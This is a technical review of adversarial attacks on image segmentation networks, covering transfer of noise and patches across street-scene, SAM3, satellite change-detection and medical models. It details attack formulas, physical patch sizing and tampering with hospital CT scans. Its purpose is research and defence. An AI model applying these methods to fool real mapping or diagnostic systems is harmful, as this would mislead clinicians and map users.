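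The number of steps also affected transfer. Noise from the VGG-based network remained as effective against other models, or became more effective, even after 10,000 steps. Noise from ResNet-based networks began to *overfit* after about five steps, as further steps fitted it to peculiarities of the source network and made it less effective against other models. Gu and colleagues therefore report the fixed-size results after 1,000 steps for FCN-8 and after five for the others. They found these numbers by checking the target models, which an outsider could not do.

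Gu and colleagues removed this problem by randomly resizing the image during the attack. At each step, the attack scales the noisy image and its correct map by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5 before computing the gradient, so the noise has to work at many sizes. With this change, more steps always helped. They tried it because segmentation networks differ in the scales at which they recognise objects, and Arnab and colleagues had found that noise made at one image size often fails at another. On Cityscapes, DeepLabV3 with ResNet-50 scored 63.5% on clean images, 21.83% under noise made on FCN-8 without resizing, and 3.83% with resizing.

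Two adversarially trained networks were much more resistant. Under noise from FCN-8 with varied sizes, a PSPNet's score fell from 73.46% to 66.89% and a DeepLabV3's from 71.42% to 58.99%. These scores only measure resistance to noise made on another network, and an attack that used the networks' own gradients could do far more damage.

The paper's title is fair for attacks that only try to damage the segmentation. The results do not contradict Xiao and colleagues' findings, because none of these attacks tried to make the model produce a chosen map. *SegTrans* still describes the transfer of ordinary attacks between segmentation models as poor, and attributes this to differences in how models use context and represent images. Its method divides an image into regions, changes their content to create varied versions, and computes noise on those versions to keep the noise from depending on one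 arrangement of the whole scene.

### Patches that worked on only one model

Shekhar and colleagues also tested each of their seven untargeted patches on the six networks it was not made for, again using Cityscapes images. The table compares three patches on each network: a random one, the one made for that network, and whichever of the other six did the most damage.

| Network | Random patch | Own patch | Worst patch from another network |
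|---|---|---|---|
| PIDNet-L | 89.96% | 79.14% | 89.82% |
| PIDNet-M | 86.19% | 73.16% | 86.13% |
| PIDNet-S | 86.52% | 77.91% | 86.29% |
| ICNet | 65.55% | 62.04% | 65.38% |
| BiSeNetV1 | 71.10% | 65.05% | 71.15% |
| BiSeNetV2 | 68.44% | 29.91% | 68.44% |
| SegFormer | 81.18% | 44.91% | 80.97% |

In all 42 pairings of a patch with a network it was not made for, the patch lowered the network's score by at most 0.23 points more than random colours would have. This held even among the three PIDNets, which are small, medium and large versions of one design. The test counted any drop in score, so the patches cannot have failed because they had to produce a particular segmentation map. Weak patches do not explain the failure either, since those made for BiSeNetV2 and SegFormer lowered the scores of their own networks by more than 35 points.

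By contrast, *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Model-Level Mixture-of-Experts Architectures for Semantic Segmentation* (Pavlitska, Eisen and Zöllner, 2024) reports that image-wide noise transferred well between networks trained on different driving scenes. The networks had the same architecture and were trained on city streets, motorways, or both. For each network, Pavlitska and colleagues computed one untargeted universal pattern that changed pixel values by up to about 13 levels. The pattern from the motorway network was the weakest. Some models that combined the city and motorway networks resisted transfer better, although an attacker who has one of the two networks already knows part of such a model.

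The two studies differ in more than the form of the attack. The Pavlitska networks had the same size and pretrained backbone, while the three PIDNets differ in size. A patch also changes only a small region, which different networks may use in different ways. Shekhar and colleagues kept each patch at one size during training, so it didn't have to work at several scales, as the noise in the 2021 study did. They also gave most patches about 15,000 updates against a single network, so the patches could easily have overfit to it. Rescaling the patch along with the scene, and testing versions from earlier in training, would show whether either choice caused the failure.

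An attacker can also optimise one patch against several networks, as Aggarwal and colleagues did with two. This requires the weights of every network used, and it does not show whether the patch would work on any other network.

### Untargeted transfer between promptable models

Promptable models such as SAM have public weights, and developers build other systems on them. An attacker without access to the final system may still have the model it was built on, which is a useful starting point for an attack.

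*Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* tested whether noise made for SAM3 would also work on the next version, SAM3.1. The attack used SAM3's weights and 100 training images to compute a single untargeted pattern with ε = 8. The unmodified pattern lowered the average precision of SAM3.1's masks from 45.75% to 13.66% over five collections of images, using text prompts. Average precision measures how well a model finds the requested objects and how accurately it outlines them. SAM3.1 kept about 30% of its score on clean images, almost the same share as SAM3 (32%).

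SAM3.1 takes the same kind of prompt as the previous version and determines in the same way whether the named object is present, so transferring an attack between them is much easier than transferring it to an unrelated model. Still, access to the previous version may be enough for an attacker.

The noise also carried over from still images to SAM3's video mode, where the model's memory of earlier frames spread the error to clean ones. In 15-frame clips, adding noise to only the first frame lowered average precision on the 14 clean frames by 4 points. With noise on the first 14 frames, the score on the last, clean frame fell from 53.94% to 43.58%.

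The same paper adapted older attacks on SAM and SAM2 to SAM3, computing new noise with SAM3's weights. One of these attacks, DarkSAM, left average precision at 59.52%, compared with 59.43% on clean images. This shows that DarkSAM's method works badly on SAM3, but it does not test whether noise computed for the older models would transfer to SAM3.

For video, *Distractors are the Real Enemy* (2026) reports that perturbations made on one tracker remained effective on others, and that they also transferred between four sizes of the SAM2.1 model. The five trackers all used the large version of SAM2.1, so they shared much of what the attack exploited. Transfer between sizes is better evidence that an attacker does not need the exact weights.

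Evidence is weaker for systems that developers adapt from SAM for other tasks. Many attacks disturb SAM's image encoder, the part that such systems are most likely to inherit. *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (2025) warns that these attacks may not transfer to the adapted systems and that researchers have barely verified whether they do. Transfer is especially difficult when the new system works on a very different kind of image.

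### Targeted transfer to promptable models

A targeted attack on SAM is meant to make the model produce a mask the attacker has chosen. *Robust SAM* credits Zheng and Zhang with a targeted attack in 2023 that worked without access to the model's weights. It also says that earlier attacks, including this one, transferred poorly between types of prompt, so noise that works when the user clicks on a point may fail when the user draws a box.

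An outsider may have to attack without knowing either the model's weights or the user's next prompt. The SAM3 noise does not depend on the prompt, because it disturbs image features that all prompts share. However, it was designed to make the requested objects disappear or their masks useless, not to make the model produce a particular false mask, so its success on SAM3.1 is no evidence that such a mask would transfer.

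## What has been shown on satellite and aerial images?

Faint noise added to a satellite or aerial image can ruin the land-cover map that a network makes from it. Such a map labels each pixel as building, road, tree, water and so on. In one study, the noise also worked on networks it was not made for. There is much less evidence for patterns that an attacker places on the ground for the camera to photograph. Most studies of these patterns target object detectors instead of segmentation models.

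An attacker who alters the image file must either supply the image or get access to it between the receiving station and the mapping model. They can then set every pixel exactly, although later resampling or compression may disturb the noise. Altering the scene requires access to the site but not to any computer. The attacker then controls only a small part of the picture and can't control the camera.

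### Noise that carries over to other networks

Xu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Universal Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, attacked land-cover maps from two collections. Vaihingen contains aerial photographs of a German town at 9 cm per pixel, and Zurich Summer contains QuickBird satellite images at 0.62 m per pixel. "Universal" in the title means that one noisy image fools many networks. Each image still gets its own noise, unlike with the universal perturbations of Metzen and colleagues.

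The method relies on a similarity between networks. Their first layers still follow the edges and textures of the image closely, and they compute much the same values even when the later layers differ. Noise that disturbs an early layer should therefore carry over better than noise computed from one network's final scores. The attacker averages ten random training images into a blurred mixture, runs both the mixture and the image under attack through a substitute network, and compares the values at the first pooling layer. The noise then makes the image's values resemble those of the mixture. The full loss, which the attack raises, is

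L = L_mix + β · L_ce

L_mix grows as the two sets of values become more alike. L_ce is the cross-entropy loss, and its weight β is only 0.0005. The attack takes five steps, adding each new gradient to a running total.

Xu and Ghamisi set both ε and the step size to 1 without stating the scale of the pixel values. They presumably mean a 0–255 scale, since a change of 1 on a 0–1 scale could turn black into white. Their formula does not limit the total change to ε, so five steps could move a value by up to 5 levels.

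The table shows the share of pixels that three networks mislabelled when the noise came from a fourth network, FCN-8. The Carlini–Wagner attack, one of the methods used for comparison, is designed to raise a wrong class's score above the correct one's.

| Images | Network attacked | Single step (FGSM) | Iterated FGSM | Carlini–Wagner | Mixture method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaihingen | U-Net | 19% | 28% | 38% | 71% |
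| Vaihingen | SegNet | 20% | 25% | 32% | 72% |
| Vaihingen | PSPNet | 18% | 26% | 34% | 69% |
| Zurich Summer | U-Net | 11% | 18% | 28% | 32% |
| Zurich Summer | SegNet | 13% | 18% | 29% | 52% |
| Zurich Summer | PSPNet | 12% | 17% | 23% | 28% |

Xu and Ghamisi call these shares success rates, but the shares include pixels that the network would have mislabelled without an attack. The single-step column gives a rough estimate of how many, because single-step noise probably had little effect on other networks. By that estimate, the mixture method added about 50 percentage points of error on Vaihingen and between 17 and 39 on Zurich Summer. Xu and Ghamisi state that it beat the other attacks by large margins in every black-box test. It did on Vaihingen, but on Zurich Summer it led Carlini–Wagner by only four points for U-Net.

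Almost all of the gain came from the early-layer loss. On Vaihingen, noise computed with cross-entropy alone made SegNet mislabel 25% of pixels. Adding the early-layer loss, which uses the mixture, raised this to 70%, and adding the running total of gradients raised it to 72%.

### Fourteen networks and one set of noisy images

Xu and Ghamisi published the noisy images made on FCN-8 as a test set called UAE-RS. They scored 14 networks on it by mean F1, which is the Dice score averaged over the classes. The table shows seven of the networks.

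| Network | Vaihingen, clean | Vaihingen, noisy | Zurich Summer, clean | Zurich Summer, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN-8 (source of the noise) | 82.2% | 22.0% | 79.9% | 40.5% |
| FCN-32 | 69.5% | 35.0% | 66.3% | 32.3% |
| SegNet | 78.7% | 17.8% | 75.6% | 35.6% |
| U-Net | 83.6% | 16.1% | 80.8% | 56.6% |
| DeepLabV3+ | 84.4% | 14.6% | 82.5% | 62.6% |
| PSPNet | 83.1% | 21.4% | 77.6% | 65.4% |
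| ContextNet | 81.2% | 47.8% | 77.9% | 63.7% |

On Vaihingen, the noise damaged U-Net and DeepLabV3+ more than FCN-8, the network it was made on. Averaged over the other 13 networks, the score fell by 52 points on Vaihingen and 24 on Zurich Summer. Each collection contributed only five test images, all from one town, so the difference between the two could be due to the sensor, the classes or the particular streets. The damage also depends on which substitute network is used to make the noise. On Zurich Summer, U-Net got 57% of pixels wrong with noise made on PSPNet, compared with 32% with noise made on FCN-8, so the method can produce more damaging noise than that in UAE-RS.

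Xu and Ghamisi suggest that networks using context from the whole image resist the noise better, citing ContextNet as an example. Their scores support this only weakly. PSPNet also pools information over the whole image, yet it lost 62 points on Vaihingen, more than most of the others. FCN-32 has no such mechanism and lost 34, about the same as ContextNet. In street scenes, wide context made networks easier to attack from a distance, so relying on it to defend against a patch would be risky.

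On the noisy images, SegNet labelled most of Vaihingen as low vegetation and most of Zurich as buildings. A person looking at these maps would easily notice the errors, but an automatic system that adds up the area of each class might not. Xu and Ghamisi do not report scores for individual classes, so it is unclear whether small classes such as cars were affected more than large ones.

### Changing one class and sparing the rest

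To go unnoticed, an attacker would have to change one class and leave the others alone. A 2024 method called SASS (Stealthy Attack for Semantic Segmentation) is designed to do this on land-cover maps. Bai, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing*, describe SASS and its masked variant, MSASS, as highly stealthy, but three of these four researchers also developed SASS, so the judgement is not independent. Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *GeoThreat*, describe the work as an attack on specific victim classes that uses a mask to restrict the noise.

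The street-scene results of Fischer and colleagues make such an attack plausible. The attack could be even easier on land-cover maps, because buildings or fields can fill a large part of a satellite image, so the background dominates the loss less than when the target is a few pedestrians. With a small class such as cars, the background would dominate again.

Noise can also be visible without looking suspicious. *Defense against Adversarial Cloud Attack on Remote Sensing Salient Object Detection* (Sun, Fu and colleagues, 2024) studies attacks that take the form of clouds. They target salient object detection, a neighbouring task in which a model picks out the most conspicuous object in the picture. Clouds are so common in satellite images that an analyst may not question one, even if it changes pixels far more than a budget of a few levels would allow.

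### Hiding or inventing a change between two dates

Many users of satellite images want to know what has changed. A *semantic change detection* model takes two images of the same place from different dates and produces three maps: the land cover at each date and a mask of changed pixels. The final output keeps the land-cover labels inside the mask and marks everything else as unchanged. An attacker can therefore cause three kinds of error, as in these invented examples.

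| What happened on the ground | What the attacked model reports | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Field became building | No change | Hidden change |
| Field stayed field | Field became building | Invented change |
| Field became building | Water became road | Wrong transition |

Yu, Xu and Ghamisi (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection*, tested six semantic change detection models on four image datasets. They used ten-step projected gradient descent with full knowledge of the model, adding noise of at most 2 levels to both images. The attack was untargeted and aimed to make the final output wrong at as many pixels as possible.

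Their main score counts a changed pixel as correct only if the model detects the change and assigns the right land cover. Averaged over the four collections, the six models scored between 61.5% and 76.0% on clean images and between 8.0% and 11.3% under attack. A second score, which measures only the mask and not the land cover, fell much less, from 71–81% to 52–61%. The attacked models still marked many of the right places as changed but misclassified the land cover there. A user who checked only whether the outlines of the changes looked plausible could miss these errors.

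The attack did little damage to the mask, mainly because it targeted the final labels. When Yu and colleagues targeted the mask instead, the models lost between 70% and 86% of their mask score.

The next table gives the range across the six models for each kind of error. The hidden share is a percentage of the real changes that the model had found before the attack, and the invented share is a percentage of all unchanged pixels. The last column covers the real changes that were still marked as changed and gives the share with the wrong transition.

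| Collection | Scene | Size of a pixel | Hidden | Invented | Wrong transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiUCD-Mini | City | 0.1 m | 2–19% | 5–18% | 99–100% |
| JL1 | Cropland | 0.75 m | 2–44% | 18–67% | 97–100% |
| SECOND | City | 0.5–3 m | 3–32% | 24–47% | 95–99% |
| LandsatSCD | Dryland | 30 m | 16–35% | 4–24% | 70–91% |

Invented changes can far outnumber hidden ones even when the percentages are similar, because most of the ground does not change. Suppose a map has 100,000 pixels, of which 10,000 really changed, and the model found 8,000 of them before the attack. For BGSNet on the SECOND images, the rates were 3.5% hidden and 47.1% invented. At those rates, the attack would hide about 280 of the 8,000 detected pixels and leave about 42,400 of the 90,000 unchanged pixels falsely marked as changed, so it would mainly create false alarms rather than conceal changes.

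The share of invented changes also overstates the attack's effect, because Yu and colleagues counted every false change on the attacked images, including those the model would have reported without any noise. They counted hidden changes only if the model had found them on the clean images.

These figures show that noise can hide and invent changes, but they don't show that an attacker can choose which changes to hide or invent. Hiding one specific new building would require a targeted attack, which Yu and colleagues list among the threats they did not cover.

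Adding random noise as a control lowered the main score by at most 0.05%. This is a weaker control than the shuffled noise of Xie and colleagues, because the random noise had a standard deviation of only half a level, while the attack could move every value by 2. The comparison shows that the models tolerate very faint random noise, but it does not show whether the attack's effect comes from the pattern of its noise or from its strength. Shifting the images by up to one pixel in each direction lowered the score by 1% to 3%.

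### Altering only one of the two images

The earlier image may be in an archive that the attacker cannot access, so Yu and colleagues also added noise to one image at a time and measured how much of its score on clean images each model lost.

| Image with noise | Loss in the whole output | Loss for the first date | Loss for the second date |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 60–73% | 84–91% | 30–59% |
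| Second only | 53–70% | 25–58% | 82–89% |
| Both | 85–90% | 86–91% | 84–90% |

Noise in the second image mainly damaged the labels for the second date, but it also lowered the models' scores for the first date by between a quarter and more than half. The models compare the two images before assigning labels, so altering the later image can cause errors in the labels for the earlier date, even if the earlier image is untouched.

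### How much does an outsider need?

The attack on change detection hardly transferred between models. Models lost 88% of their score on average when the noise was made with their own weights, but only 4.4% when it was made with another model's. The largest loss from transferred noise was 27%, between two models with the same encoder, which agrees with the earlier finding that a shared backbone helps attacks transfer.

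These findings don't necessarily contradict the 2022 results, which two of the same researchers produced, because the attacks were different. Yu and colleagues computed their noise from the final output of one model. When the 2022 study tried attacks of that kind, the iterated version of FGSM raised the errors of other networks by only a few points. The large losses came from noise aimed at the early layers, which Yu and colleagues did not try on change detection. They warn that the weak transfer they found does not prove security against outsiders.

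For outsiders, the public network that the developers adapted to satellite images may be a better substitute than a mapping model of their own. Bai and colleagues computed noise on such public networks without using the adapted model, its training images or its list of classes. They chose a group of units inside the public network and adjusted the noise to raise the units' values, assuming that the adapted model had inherited some of the same weights. The noise lowered the accuracy of unseen models by 48% on one collection of overhead images and 60% on another. Those models gave one label to each image, such as "harbour" or "forest". Segmentation networks may have the same weakness, but they were not included in these tests.

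### The size of a patch from above

The first limit for an attacker on the ground is pixel size. A square sheet 3 m wide covers 100 pixels if each pixel is 0.3 m wide, but only 9% of one pixel if each is 10 m wide.

The table repeats the calculation for several kinds of image. Its last column shows how wide a pattern must be on the ground to span 60 pixels, roughly the smallest patch that worked in Mirsky's tests on street scenes. The 60-pixel figure is only a rough guide, because the size a patch needs also depends on the network and the attacker's goal.

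| Images | Size of a pixel | Pixels covered by a 3 m square | Ground width of 60 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaihingen, from the air | 0.09 m | 1,111 | 5.4 m |
| Detailed aerial photographs | 0.3 m | 100 | 18 m |
| Zurich Summer, from a satellite | 0.62 m | 23 | 37 m |
| JL1 | 0.75 m | 16 | 45 m |
| Medium-resolution satellite images | 10 m | 0.09 | 600 m |
| LandsatSCD | 30 m | 0.01 | 1.8 km |

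A patch of the necessary size would fit on a house roof at a resolution of 9 cm per pixel. It would need a warehouse roof at 0.62 m per pixel and would be as large as an airfield at 10 m per pixel.

An object smaller than a pixel still changes the pixel's brightness, because the sensor averages the light from the whole area the pixel covers. For example, a black sheet measuring 3 m by 3 m covers 9% of a 10 m pixel. If the ground has a brightness of 200, the sheet would darken the pixel by 18 levels, ignoring blur. That exceeds the budget of many digital attacks, but the sheet changes only one pixel, so it can't show a pattern. To imitate image-wide noise over 100 by 100 pixels, the attacker would have to place up to 10,000 such sheets across a square kilometre.

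Image resolution does not limit digital noise as it limits physical patches. Yu and colleagues' attack on the LandsatSCD images reduced the models' scores by between 56% and 88%, although a 3 m square on the ground would cover only a hundredth of a pixel in those images.

Tiling also limits how much of an image a patch can affect. Satellite images are too large for a network to process at once, so software normally cuts them into square tiles. If the network processes each tile separately, a patch cannot affect anything outside its own tile, even if the network uses context from a wide area. The JL1 tiles are 256 pixels wide, or 192 m on the ground, and the HiUCD-Mini tiles are only about 26 m wide. The attacker may not know where the cuts fall, and a cut through the patch would split its pattern between two tiles.

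### Light, time and invisible colours

A patch keeps nearly the same size in every satellite image because the satellite's distance from the ground hardly varies. This avoids the changes in size that weakened patches in street scenes. But an image from above has no fixed "up", so the pattern may have to work at any rotation.

Other obstacles come from the conditions under which a satellite takes pictures:

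- **Atmosphere.** Haze scatters extra light into the camera and reduces contrast, so dark colours look lighter and fine differences fade. Thick cloud hides the patch altogether.
- **Sun angle.** The brightness of a surface changes with the hour and the season, and shadows from buildings or trees can cover part of the pattern.
- **Revisit time.** Days or weeks may pass before the satellite returns. The patch has to survive the weather until then, and the attacker gets few chances to see how it looks from orbit and correct it.
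- **Extra spectral bands.** Many sensors record light that people cannot see. Healthy leaves reflect near-infrared light strongly, while most green paint does not, so a painted lawn can look right to a person and wrong to the network.

The last point applies to the networks that Xu and Ghamisi attacked, which used near-infrared, red and green channels. They could change all three channels freely in the image file, but an attacker on the ground would need materials with the right near-infrared reflection as well as the right colours. An ordinary printer can't control near-infrared reflection.

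### Patches tested from above

Bai and colleagues describe an early example, a 2018 study by Czaja and colleagues that simulated a physical attack on a satellite image classifier. The study added a patch to the image file and used the data recorded with the image to make the patch look as if it had been on the ground. Altering a small region was enough to change the classifier's output.

*Digital-to-Physical Visual Consistency Optimization* (2024) addresses the mismatch between a patch pasted into an image and a real one. The method adjusts the patch's appearance to the imaging conditions of the background as it computes the patch, so that the pattern does not depend on colours the camera would never record. The researchers tested it on an aerial object detector with three-dimensional scenes from a graphics program, which let them control the environment. Rendered scenes are closer to reality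 than a photograph with a patch pasted in, but they contain only the effects that the program simulates.

The work closest to segmentation is Hao, Dang and Li's 2025 attack on building change detection. Yu and colleagues describe it as a physical patch attack that alters only the later image and disrupts the map of changed buildings. That map labels every pixel, but only as changed or unchanged, so the attack is not evidence that a patch can make a land-cover model replace one class with another.

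None of these studies tested a land-cover segmentation model on photographs of a real patch, and results for object detectors don't show whether such a patch would work. A detector misses a car if its confidence in one box falls below a threshold. To hide the same car from a segmentation model, the attacker has to change the label of nearly every pixel of the car. A car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide covers about 90 pixels at 0.3 m per pixel, and a patch of one square metre on its roof covers about 11. The patch would have to change the labels of the other 79 through its effect on how the model interprets nearby pixels.

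If the patch covers the whole object, it may succeed mainly by hiding the object rather than through its adversarial pattern, since a plain tarpaulin would also hide a car from above. A convincing test would photograph the object under the computed pattern, under a random pattern of the same size and colours, and under ordinary camouflage, then compare the model's labels under the patch and around it.

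### Defences for maps made from above

Researchers have adapted several defences to satellite and aerial images. *A Gradual Adversarial Training Method for Semantic Segmentation* (*Remote Sensing*, 2024) applies adversarial training. Yu and colleagues also cite the Global Feature Attention Network, a 2023 design for segmenting aerial images under attack, and UAD-RS, which uses a diffusion model to clean the image before the mapping network receives it. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, so it can make an attacked image look more like an ordinary satellite image.

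Fu and colleagues describe a defence against patches that Pathak and colleagues developed for object detection from drones. It treats the patch as an obstruction and tries to restore the part of the object behind it. On a land-cover map, this might repair the labels under a patch, but a restored roof or field would be a guess, and a wrong guess would put a false label on the map.

UAE-RS gives developers a common set of attacked images, but it is a weak test of any of these defences because its noise is fixed, and Xu and Ghamisi computed it on FCN-8 without knowing which defence would be used against it. A defence that cleans satellite images could lose most of its benefit once the attacker accounts for the cleaning, as JPEG compression did in the tests by Arnab and colleagues. To test such a defence, developers would need to attack the cleaning step and the mapping network together.

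## What has been shown on medical images?

An attacker who knows a network's weights can add faint noise to a medical image and make the network draw almost any outline in place of the real one. In a study of chest X-rays, the same attack failed completely when the attacker had a near-copy of the network instead of the network itself. Forging a scan is a separate threat, in which the attacker adds a realistic tumour to the image or removes one, deceiving the radiologist as well as the software.

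### How scans differ from street scenes and maps

Many medical models have only two classes, such as lesion and background, so each pixel has only one possible wrong label and a target map is just a shape. The lesion often fills only a small part of the image, so researchers score it separately from the background.

X-rays, CT and ultrasound are greyscale, and their files can store more than 256 levels of brightness. The chest X-rays in *Adversarial Heart Attack* (Bortsova, Dubost and colleagues, 2021) have 12 bits per pixel, or 4,096 levels. Rounding removes a change of a quarter of a level on the 0–255 scale from an ordinary photograph, but the same change is about four levels in a 12-bit file, so very faint noise might survive saving. However, radiologists adjust brightness and contrast while they read a scan, and Bortsova and colleagues warn that this could reveal noise that nobody would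 notice at the default setting.

CT and MRI scans are volumes made of many slices. All the segmentation attacks below targeted flat images or single slices, so they do not show whether a false outline would stay consistent across slices. An outline that jumped between slices would be easy to spot.

The attacker also has to reach the image after the scanner records it. Hospitals store scans on a central server (a picture archiving and communication system, or PACS), which passes them to the radiologists' workstations. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) found 1,849 medical image servers and 842 PACS servers exposed to the internet. In a penetration test, they intercepted and altered CT scans on the network of a working hospital. Some attackers would not need to break in, because they supply the image themselves. Bortsova and colleagues give the example of a healthcare provider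 that manipulates a diagnosis to claim more from an insurer.

### Forging the tumour itself

Mirsky and colleagues altered the tissue shown in CT scans rather than adding noise to confuse a network. They trained one generative network on scans with lung cancer and another on healthy scans. Each learned to fill in a missing block of a scan so that it fitted the surrounding tissue. The first network therefore adds a cancer to the block, and the second replaces a cancer with healthy tissue.

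Three radiologists then diagnosed 70 altered and 30 authentic scans. According to *Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* (2021), they had two, five and seven years of experience. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with an added tumour and judged 94% of those with a removed tumour to be healthy. After Mirsky and colleagues told them about the attack, they still misdiagnosed 60% of the added tumours and 87% of the removed ones. The warning helped much less with removals, perhaps because a removal leaves nothing suspicious to examine.

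An automatic lung cancer screening model misdiagnosed every patient whose scan had been altered. Its diagnoses were reasonable for the scans it received. Making such a model resistant to noise would not help, because the false tumour looks like a real one. The forger also does not need the model's weights.

Adversarial noise does not visibly change the anatomy in a scan, so a radiologist who opens the attacked scan still sees the tumour and may notice that the computer's outline is in the wrong place. The danger is greatest where people rely on the output without checking it, for example when software calculates a tumour's volume from the outline.

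### Borrowing another patient's outline

A false outline is more likely to escape notice if it has a plausible shape. Dense Adversary Generation (DAG) only makes pixels wrong, and Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Impact of Adversarial Examples on Deep Learning Models for Biomedical Image Segmentation*, point out that the resulting shape would immediately give the tampering away on a medical image. Their adaptive segmentation mask attack (ASMA) uses the outline from another image in the collection as its target map:

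xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + αₙ · Pₙ

Pₙ = Σ over pixels not yet at their target label [ ∇ₓ fᵢ(tᵢ) ]

αₙ = β · IoU(target map, current output) + τ

Here fᵢ(tᵢ) is the network's score for the target label at pixel i, and β and τ are small constants. At each step, the attacker compares the output with the target map and raises the target scores only at pixels where the two differ. If a background pixel changes to the lesion class, the sum includes it until it returns to its target label. As fewer pixels contribute, the total gradient tends to shrink, so the attack increases the step size αₙ.

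Suppose the real lesion and the target shape each cover 1,000 pixels and overlap on 400. At the start, 600 pixels have to become background and 600 have to become lesion, so 1,200 pixels contribute to the gradient. The IoU is 400/1,600 (25%). Once half of each group has changed, 600 pixels still contribute, the IoU is 700/1,300 (54%), and the step size has roughly doubled.

Ozbulak and colleagues tested the attack on two U-Nets, one trained to outline the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, in photographs of the retina, and the other to outline skin lesions. The table gives averages over 1,000 attacked images, with the largest change converted to the 0–255 scale. The "fixed" version keeps every pixel in the sum throughout.

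| Images | Version | IoU with target map | Pixels matching target map | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optic disc | Fixed | 47% | 94% | 56 levels |
| Optic disc | Adaptive | 94% | 99% | 43 levels |
| Optic disc | Adaptive, growing steps | 97% | 99% | 43 levels |
| Skin lesion | Fixed | 43% | 88% | 61 levels |
| Skin lesion | Adaptive | 89% | 98% | 41 levels |
| Skin lesion | Adaptive, growing steps | 89% | 98% | 41 levels |

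Almost all the improvement came from dropping the pixels that had already reached their target. The growing steps added three points on the optic disc and nothing on skin lesions.

A change of 41 or 43 levels is far above the limits of 8 or 10 in most street-scene tests. But few pixels can have changed that much, because the square root of the summed squared changes was only 2.47 for the retinal images and 3.88 for the skin images, with pixel values between 0 and 1. In a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, 3.88 would mean a typical change of about two levels. Ozbulak and colleagues call the noise mostly invisible to the naked eye, but they did not test this with doctors.

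They also do not report how much the borrowed outline overlapped with the network's original output, so some of the 97% may have existed before the attack. The attacker knew the network's weights. The paper mentions that the noise transferred to other models but gives no figures.

### Heart symbols in chest X-rays

Bortsova and colleagues made a network outline the heart in a chest X-ray as the heart symbol from a playing card, while its outlines of the lungs and collarbones stayed correct. The network was a smaller variant of U-Net, trained on 100 X-rays, and they tested the attack on 20 others. They used 100 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), with IoU as the loss. A single step (FGSM) did not produce the symbol.

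For the black-box test, they computed the noise on a second network with the same design and training procedure. The two networks shared 77 of their 100 training images, so this attacker knew far more than most outsiders would. The table gives the IoU between the network's heart outline and the symbol, with the noise budget converted to the 0–255 scale.

| Noise budget | Small symbol, white-box | Small symbol, black-box | Large symbol, white-box | Large symbol, black-box |
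|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε ≈ 1.3 | 88.0% | 34.3% | 66.7% | 43.3% |
| ε ≈ 2.6 | 96.9% | 35.3% | 83.2% | 43.2% |
| ε ≈ 5 | 97.8% | 36.8% | 95.2% | 43.4% |
| ε ≈ 10 | 98.4% | 41.2% | 98.7% | 38.9% |
| ε ≈ 20 | 98.6% | 28.9% | 99.1% | 13.1% |

With known weights and a budget of about 5, the output matched the symbol more closely than it normally matched a real heart (an IoU of 87.3%). The black-box scores do not show partial success, because a correct heart outline would score about as well as most of those attacks did. The white-box results imply that the small symbol overlaps the real heart by about 34% and the large one by about 42%.

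In a separate untargeted test, noise from the second network still lowered the mean IoU over the five structures from 90.3% to 74.7% at a budget of about 5 and to 12.7% at about 20. Bortsova and colleagues call the loss slight, but that is true only at the smallest budgets. On street scenes too, noise made on one network lowered another network's accuracy but did not make it output the attacker's chosen map.

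They conclude from the failed transfer that the risk of targeted manipulation is limited as long as the weights stay secret. But they tried only ordinary PGD, and they note that attacks designed for transfer might work better. The conclusion also does not apply to hospitals whose software uses publicly available weights.

The symbol shows that the network had not learned what shape a heart should have. It is weaker evidence that an attacker can add any object anywhere, because the symbol always sat at the centre of the real heart. When Bortsova and colleagues tried to extend outlines into unsuitable tissue, they met some resistance:

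- **Large symbols.** Parts of the large symbol reached into the lungs, where the network sometimes labelled them as background. More noise reduced this problem.
- **Enlarged lungs.** With a budget of about 5, the network mostly refused to extend a lung into the air outside the body. At a resizing factor of 1.8, the overlap with the target was 78% for the left lung and 83% for the right.
- **Shrunken collarbones.** The lung outline often closed in around the smaller collarbone, although the target map had background there. The network had apparently learned that the two structures touch.

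Resizing the heart worked much better, with an overlap of at least 95% at every scaling factor from 0.4 to 1.8. A resized outline could also matter more to a patient than a playing-card symbol, because an enlarged heart is a sign of disease and a slightly smaller outline would look normal.

### Three recent tests

Newer studies have extended the tests to ultrasound, MRI and models that take text prompts. Dietrich and McShannon attacked a U-Net that outlines thyroid nodules in ultrasound images, without using its weights (*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound*, 2026). Wang and Xu used FGSM to attack four variants of U-Net that outline the stomach and bowels in MRI slices (*Susceptibility of Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Segmentation Models*, 2024). Budathoki and Dhakal adapted CLIPSeg, which outlines whatever a text prompt describes,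 to medical images and then attacked it (*Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Vision-Language Models in Medical Image Segmentation*, 2025).

| Images | Attacker | Test images | Attack | Dice before | Dice after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid ultrasound | Black-box, 500 queries | 31 | Speckle near the outline | 76% | 47% |
| Thyroid ultrasound | Black-box, 500 queries | 31 | Altered frequencies | 76% | 65% |
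| Abdominal MRI, four networks | White-box | At most 3,776 | Single step, ε ≈ 2.3 | 75–80% | 38–46% |
| Polyps in endoscopy | White-box | Not stated | Single step / PGD | 89% | 68% / 79% |
| Skin lesions | White-box | Not stated | Single step / PGD | 92% | 80% / 90% |
| Heart ultrasound | White-box | Not stated | Single step / PGD | 90% | 73% / 34% |

The last three rows are for a budget of 0.03, which is about 8 levels if the scale runs from 0 to 1.

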